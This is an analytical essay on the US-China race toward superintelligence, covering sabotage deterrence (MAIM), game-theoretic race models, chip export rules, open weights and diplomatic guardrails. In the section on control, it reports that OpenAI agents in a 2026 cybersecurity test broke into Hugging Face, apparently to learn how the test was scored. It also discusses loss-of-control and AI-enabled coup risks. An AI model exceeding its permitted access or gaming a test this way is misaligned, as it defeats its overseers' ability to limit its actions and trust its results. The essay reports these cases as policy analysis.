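Some strategists think the fear of sabotage could keep the peace between rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a superpower would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger its own survival, rather than let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If both sides expect this, each has a reason not to try to build superintelligence alone.

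The threatened actions form a ladder:

- Spies and hackers find out how far the rival's project has got.
- Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs, so that the model performs badly.
- Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles or saboteurs destroy the buildings, chips or power supply.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking AI dominance, already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. The United States and China probably could disrupt some of each other's data centres, as the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon's years inside American networks suggest. But deterrence also requires someone to hold back for fear of attack, and there is little sign that anyone is doing so. American companies are speeding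 up their research, and those who want to slow down mostly worry about losing control of AI, not about Chinese sabotage.

The hardest problem for MAIM is knowing when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that chips, computing power and data centres, which outsiders can observe most easily, are poor signs of how close a project is to superintelligence. Even people inside a laboratory can struggle to tell. METR could not pin down how much Anthropic's research had sped up despite having access to the company's internal data, and a foreign spy agency would probably know less.

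An attack must also set back the target's AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier call for a moratorium on frontier AI, which governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary. His proposal would work only if outsiders can recognise a dangerous stage of progress and interrupting it will prevent smarter-than-human AI. But destroying a data centre doesn't destroy a finished model if its developers keep a copy elsewhere. If a company spread its work over ten sites, an attack on one might destroy only a tenth of its chips.

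Advocates can reply that satellites can still see the enormous sites that the largest training runs need, but that may not last. *The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges that projects would be harder to monitor if training were spread across many sites or algorithms became more efficient. An attack could still matter even if it only delayed a project. If sabotage set American AI back six months while China kept working, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months. America would then have a strong motive to sabotage China's AI in return.

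That exchange could grow into a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly to critics that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is better to turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a race would otherwise be peaceful, but it doesn't make the red line any clearer. Letting rivals see more of a data centre would also help them work out what to attack.

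### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against racing. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a racing state would have to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of its AI, and stop the people in charge of that AI from taking over the state.

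According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of these conditions:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and America has no need to race either.
- America hides its progress. But data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China thinks it might win the race itself. But then the race is so close that America has no time to spare for safety.

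If China can steal American research, the United States helps China keep up by racing, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

The reply to the first condition works only for a state that races out of fear. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or expected China's complacency to end, might see that complacency as an opportunity. Katzke and Futerman exclude such governments by assuming that states are mainly defensive.

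They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. One country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table matches its description only if each cell lists the second player's payoff first. If the first player's payoff came first, as is usual, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

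If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a country would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

That low figure depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing while the rival holds back. If W stands for that value and the other payoffs stay the same, the confidence needed is 1 / (11 − W):

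| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, racing is better for each country whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would be better off if neither did.

The dangers of racing determine which row applies. Suppose leaders value dominance at 15 and a disaster at zero. If they see an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers, they have a 51 percent chance of getting past all three, and racing alone is worth about 7.7. They should then hold back if they are at least 30 percent confident that their rival will too. If they see a 90 percent chance for each danger, racing alone is worth 10.9, and they should always race. A government that is optimistic about the dangers could therefore accept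 the paper's assumptions and still reject its conclusion.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. In it, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard both outcomes as equally bad, they should build it. But the example leaves out war. If racing also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total chance of disaster from racing would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that made a Chinese project less likely would also make holding back the safer choice.

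### Preventing an attack, or preparing one

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller examines how a state might discourage attacks on its AI projects. Under one approach, which he calls "protect and preempt", the state defends, hides and reinforces its data centres, and keeps spare capacity so that it can recover. Most of this costs money immediately and may slow the state's own AI. An attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected, such as a power line or an engineer. The approach can also include striking the would-be attacker first, which risks starting the war the state wanted to avoid.

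A state could instead "threaten and respond". America's nuclear and conventional forces probably discourage China from firing missiles at American data centres. They do less to deter a small act of sabotage, especially if nobody can prove who did it. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race either, because it might sacrifice some of its own AI industry to do more damage to the leader's. Announcing exactly which attacks would bring retaliation makes the threat more believable, but the rival then knows how far it can safely go.

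Mueller's remaining approach is to "reassure and reward" the rival, so that it sees less need to attack. He gives the example of Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought peace would be worse. The United States could share technology, allow more outside scrutiny, or even leave some of its AI infrastructure open to attack so that China could punish it for breaking its word. But that last option conflicts with protecting data centres.

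Spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks seem the most useful, because they make sabotage less attractive without threatening anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later developed this into a plan to make America's AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. The plan aims to avoid disaster, whoever reaches AGI first. It suits people who doubt that a lead would be decisive, because resilience would not be enough if a lead could defeat every defence.

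Stokes gives more attention to stopping China. In his August 2026 report for CNAS, he recommends an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centres. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. At an event on 3 September, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need.

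The proposed strikes got most of the attention, as in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), although Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports criticism of the proposal as extremely reckless and says it would push technological competition towards a shooting war.

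Planning for a strike on a rival's data centres is less reckless than headlines suggest, because leaders who have never considered the consequences might make a worse decision in a crisis. But if the United States claims the right to bomb a rival's data centres before the rival builds AGI, China can claim the same right, and has more reason to use it because the United States is ahead in AI.

American companies' data centres abroad may be easier targets than those at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres abroad may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack shows that data centres can become targets, but because Iran was already at war with the United States, it is weak evidence of whether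 a country would start a war to destroy them.

### Whether the winner would control its own AI

A state might win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider this the main difference from earlier arms races, in which a state had to worry only about falling behind or starting a war. An AI might pursue the wrong goals because its designers specified them badly, or because it behaved well in training for reasons that no longer applied after training.

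One of their examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The incident shows that developers cannot yet rely on AI to stay within the limits they set, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on its owner.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the danger of losing control of AI is greater if AI can bring a decisive advantage, because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's too. A lead would also be most likely to become decisive if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to check whether their safety methods still worked. The point about speed applies much more to Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion than to a country that slowly outgrew its rivals. The paper does not estimate how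 likely a loss of control is.

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would give America time to make its AI safe. With an eight-month lead, it could spend three months on safety and still be five months ahead, though it couldn't also use those three months to build weapons. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and that its government would make safety a priority. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

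If several projects race, the most careless one may determine the outcome. If five projects each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23 percent.

Even an AI that followed orders would give enormous power to whoever issued them. Katzke and Futerman warn that a company, a project leader or a few security officials could gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had gained over its rivals. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers to cooperate, but an army run by AI might include few people who could refuse. Katzke and Futerman suggest building AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, though they doubt that a fast, secret race would leave time to do this properly.

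The possibility of a coup in Washington undermines the argument that America should seek dominance to protect democracy, although AI could still let a dictator there dominate China. It would also make Chinese leaders less willing to trust American promises, because the people who made them might not end up controlling the AI. The risk that America could lose control of the AI gives China another motive for sabotage, even if it trusted American intentions completely.

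### How a false belief could start a war

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than what it can really do. Suppose Chinese leaders thought that a cyberattack would halve America's chance of gaining a decisive advantage but carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, which they considered as bad as America gaining that advantage. Attacking would seem the better choice to them if they put America's chance above about 18 percent, even if the true chance were 1 percent. The United States made a mistake of this kind in 2003, when it invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

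None of the countries whose nuclear programmes foreign states have bombed had nuclear weapons. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first bomb test in 1964 but decided against it. This record suggests that an open attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is unlikely.

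Rendall and colleagues give two further reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would find it hard to justify risking nuclear war over apparently harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk over AI if they could see a rival's systems going through an intelligence explosion. Secret sabotage seems much more likely than an open attack, because leaders could hope to deny it.

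Belief in a decisive lead could also make existing disputes more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis over the island would also be a crisis over AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view of AI now dominates thinking in Washington and raises the risk of conflict with China, including over Taiwan.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would reduce these misunderstandings. In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps is probably right that openness would help, but a state that thinks it is racing for dominance has a strong incentive to keep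 secrets.

It isn't clear that China is racing America to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They might change their minds if they believed that coming second meant permanent subjection.

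Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to attract investment with dramatic claims, which Chinese leaders also hear.

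## What each view predicts and recommends

The three positions imply different outcomes over the next five years. Few of their supporters have published forecasts precise enough to check, so the table shows what their arguments suggest for the end of 2031.

| | A lead becomes militarily decisive | AI's main effect is economic and spreads | Growth makes one state dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead over China in AI | More than two years, or less if research is very fast | Less than a year | Moderate in models, larger in chips and robots |
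| Economic gains | Large in the leading state, but less important than weapons | Moderate, and shared by most countries that adopt AI | The leading state grows several points faster than everyone else |
| Weapons | The leader fields AI-designed weapons that its rival cannot match | Both states field similar drones and software within a year or two of each other | Little difference yet, because wealth buys weapons later |
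| Nuclear forces | The rival scatters its launchers, sends more submarines to sea and relies more on launch on warning | Gradual modernisation, mostly unrelated to AI | Little change until the poorer state fears it cannot keep up |
| Signs against the view | AI research speeds up several times over, but China stays within a year and new weapons still take five years | A two-year gap on private tests, or a new weapon that a peer cannot counter | Growth stays below 4 percent although AI can do most jobs, or the leader's inventions spread freely |

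The gap between American and Chinese AI is the best test between the military view and the view that AI's benefits will spread, because evaluators measure it every few months. The size of China's nuclear arsenal is a poor test. The arsenal was already growing fast, so a larger one in 2031 would prove little about AI. It would be stronger evidence for the military view if China suddenly dispersed its mobile launchers after an American advance in AI.

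Five years is too short to test the argument about growth. In Davidson's equation, the larger economy's lead grows only slowly for the first decade or two. Even if American output grew five percentage points faster than the rest of the world's until 2031, the American share of world output would rise only from 25 percent to about 30 percent, and exchange rates alone can move that share by a few points.

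### Racing and secrecy

If the first state to build superintelligence could disarm every other state, it would make sense to spend almost anything to be first, provided that the state could control its AI and avoid a war while building it. If rivals catch up within months, a crash programme mostly brings the same benefits slightly sooner. For example, if AGI would add 1 percent to American output, or about $340 billion a year, getting it six months earlier would gain the country about $170 billion. If the programme cost $500 billion, the country would lose about $330 billion overall.

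Someone who expects economic growth to be decisive would put more of the money into chips, power stations and robot factories, because the best AI model is of limited use to an economy that cannot run many copies of it.

Secrecy can mean locking up model weights or hiding how far a project has got. Locking up weights makes sense on nearly every view, though it matters less if rivals can soon build an equivalent. Hiding progress is riskier because, while it might keep a rival from finding out in time to attack, it also makes the rival assume the worst. If AI's main benefit comes from wide use, secrecy also reduces that benefit day to day, because engineers can't learn from methods they never see.

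Officials' beliefs about a lead in AI affect what they recommend, as RAND found in its "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which participants advised the American president on a crisis. First, intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold, and asked for government support.

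Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, although it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also gave more weight to options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

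Six runs of one scenario can't show how a real government would behave. The scenario opened with a Chinese crash programme, which may have made a race seem natural, and people who already favoured tough policies may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. The exercises still support Mueller's point that beliefs about AGI could cause a crisis whether or not they are true. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last.

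### The chip rules in force

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 it both loosened and tightened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used to presume it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Since January it has considered applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the seller must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.

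This left Chinese companies free to rent better chips abroad. Megaspeed, for example, is a Singapore-based company that has served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now restricts such rentals. Together, the main rules work like this:

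| What a company wants to do | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ship chips more powerful than the H200 class to China | Officials presume they will refuse a licence |
| Ship H200-class chips to China | Case-by-case review, with total shipments capped at half of American sales of that chip |
| Ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's data centre in another country | Officials presume they will refuse a licence |
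| Ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Licence required |
| Ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence required, unless the customer belongs to an American company and the seller reports the sale |

The limit on rentals is quite low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips of similar speed, which would take about five months on 760 chips.

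The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company might stay below the limit by renting 700 chips at each of 20 unconnected centres. Training one large model across them would be awkward, but the company could run many copies of a finished one. The rule is therefore better at slowing China's progress at the frontier than at slowing its use of AI.

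Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may change. The government also withdrew a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which it had never enforced. Another rule, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, is suspended until 10 January 2027. Many members of Congress want tougher laws, including one that would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

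### Whether chip controls are worth having

Chip controls are most valuable to someone who expects a lead in AI to be militarily decisive, because they could make the American lead last longer. To that person, licensing the H200 for export to China was reckless. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Together they have about as much computing power as 260,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or roughly five times that of all the chips Huxiu estimates DeepSeek has.

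But Beijing, not the American government, kept those chips out of China by withholding approval for large-scale imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China let ByteDance and Tencent bring in some chips but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. If Chinese leaders believed that the next year would decide the future of the world, they would probably have taken the chips. They seem to care more about building an independent chip industry, although they may also distrust American hardware.

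Export controls also carry a risk, which matters most if a lead in AI is decisive. They show Chinese leaders that America wants to keep China behind, and they make Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made, even more important to both sides.

Those who expect AI to spread anyway tend to see the controls as wasteful. The direct cost is small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. A year of sales at that rate would come to about 0.03 percent of American output. The larger worry is that Chinese companies will switch to Chinese chips, and America will lose the customers and its influence over them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).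 Beijing's import limits weaken his argument, because China was trying to replace American chips even when it could buy them.

On the view that growth could be decisive, controls might help by slowing China's purchases of hardware, though RAND's simulations suggest that denying hardware to a rival works poorly once an intelligence explosion has begun. The November rule could also drive away countries that America needs. The five countries with new licence requirements produce 4 to 5 percent of world output. On Davidson's figures, America and its main allies produce barely half of world output, so pushing others towards China would be risky.

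### Open weights and adoption

Publishing a model's weights is dangerous if a few months' lead could be decisive, because a rival can download the model the same day. If the gains from AI come from wide use, publication is one of the cheapest ways to get them, since any firm can adapt the model without paying its developer. A leader trying to outgrow the rest of the world economically would want to keep its best models within its borders. A follower has reason to publish its models, because doing so makes the leader's less profitable and encourages other countries to build on the follower's technology.

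China's policy fits the follower's interest quite well. Its "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council announced in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says that Chinese developers compete on kinds of progress besides the frontier, partly because of this official focus and partly because of the constraints they face. Beijing also uses open models to court other countries, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

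In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. ChinaTalk adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft would let China keep spreading its open models while retaining some control over unpublished technology.

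The policy that follows most directly from Ding's work is to train engineers and help ordinary firms adopt AI. This seems useless in a race that will end within two years, because an engineering degree takes four. But it would do little harm, and it would also help if economic growth turned out to be decisive. The main risk of waste is that AI agents could soon do the engineers' work.

American leaders talk more about winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" from AI was China getting ahead, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said AI could "create superpowers" (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a March White House framework that refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance"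 and asks Congress not to create an AI regulator. A June order asked some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary.

These policies don't fit any one view. The US government licensed the H200 in return for a 25 percent tariff, which it would not have done if it were convinced that AI would decide the balance of power. But it is also trying to stop Chinese companies from renting a thousand chips in Malaysia, which it would not do if it thought of AI as ordinary commerce. President Trump acknowledged the tension on the day his government issued the November rule, when he suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

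### Protecting nuclear forces

A state that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead should make its nuclear weapons harder to find and its command networks harder to hack. A state whose rival is growing richer should do the same, since a secure deterrent would let it stay independent. For those who expect no great military change, these measures are an inexpensive precaution in case they are wrong.

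Some ways of protecting nuclear forces are dangerous on any view. If China kept more missiles ready to launch on warning, it would be less vulnerable to a surprise attack, but a false alarm could more easily trigger a launch. Quieter submarines, better decoys and isolated command computers don't have that drawback. An American strategist who hoped to dominate China would still object to China having them, while one who mainly feared war should welcome them.

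### Agreements between rivals

An agreement to limit AI is most valuable if a race could end with one state dominating the others, but that is also when each side gains most by cheating. If followers always catch up, neither side gives up much by accepting limits, so a deal is easier to reach but less necessary. If the main effect is economic, a promise not to build dangerous AI would not reassure a country that fears its rival's economy will outgrow its own. That country would need assurances about trade and technology that could last for decades.

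Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After their May summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI, but America at first made no matching statement (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

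Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Trump admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" of these, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The American government later said both men believed people should be involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

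The safety channel is worth having on any view because it could help prevent a misunderstanding. The guardrails don't yet limit anything because they haven't been defined, so the agreement is little evidence of whether either government would slow down.

Some Chinese officials may be taking the danger more seriously. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A LessWrong post on Trump and superintelligence quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not a policy, but it makes it harder to believe that America could race to superintelligence without Chinese leaders understanding what was happening.

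Ferguson argues for a new détente based on AI arms control, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. The comparison is encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements while they still distrusted each other. It also suggests that leaders may not act until they have been badly frightened. The arms treaties of the 1970s mostly limited missiles and submarines, which satellites could count, but progress in AI is much harder to monitor from outside.

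### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Amodei opposes a general pause but wants American companies to move more carefully without waiting for China. In November, the second part of his *We Must Pace the Frontier* outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

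The wait would shorten the American lead by less than it seems. Suppose a new model would double the pace of research, and its developer waited 90 days before using it for research. Research would continue at the old pace, so the company would fall 90 days of old-pace progress behind where it could have been, which is 45 days of work at the doubled pace. An eight-month lead would shrink to about six and a half months. Three such waits in quick succession might use up more than half of the lead, unless China waited too.

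Waiting makes sense for someone who fears losing control of AI more than losing a month or two of the lead over China. Amodei favours both slower development and chip controls, since the controls lengthen the lead that the waits use up. To someone who thinks a lead of any length could be decisive, even a 45-day wait might seem too long. People who think AI will spread slowly through the economy would expect to lose almost nothing by waiting, but they might also see little need to wait.

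David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection has some merit, because Anthropic could afford evaluators and safety reports more easily than a small competitor. But the wait would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The objection is also about who would benefit from the rules, and doesn't address whether it is safe to let a new model start building its successor at once.

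### Choosing without knowing which view is right

A government has to choose its policies before it knows who is right. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman suggest how it could do so. They describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether followers can easily catch up, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

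| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls, seek restraint with China |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Keep the frontier secure, go more carefully, win other countries' trust |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Build defences against cyber, biological and other attacks |
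| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or to block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research for the long term and push adoption |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, publish or license safe models |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

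Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crash programme would bring a benefit of 100 in World 1 and a loss of 20 in any other. It would be worthwhile only if World 1 had at least a 17 percent chance. Better security for model weights might bring a benefit of only 40 in World 1 but a loss of just 1 elsewhere, so a 3 percent chance would be enough.

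Sullivan and Feldman list several policy priorities that do reasonably well in most of the eight worlds: computing power, energy, robotics and manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, and cooperation with allies. They also recommend managing risk in all eight, though the main danger changes from loss of control to misuse if AI stops short of superintelligence. Chip controls are less dependable. They are essential in World 1 and useful in World 5, but may only gain time in World 3 and could hinder the spread of American technology in World 7.

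When a government is unsure, policies it can reverse are safer. It can suspend a chip licence within days, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. So even someone who thinks open models are usually best has a good reason to delay publishing one with dangerous abilities.

The three questions are linked, as Sullivan and Feldman partly recognise. They expect China to start racing almost immediately if America reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1. An American crash programme might have the same effect much sooner.

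Sullivan and Feldman say that even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence, but the military argument depends on whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, which their framework also leaves out. Adding that question would split World 1 in two. If superintelligence could disarm China, a new Manhattan Project might bring dominance. If it couldn't, the project would make America stronger, at great expense and at the risk of war, but America would still have to bargain with China.
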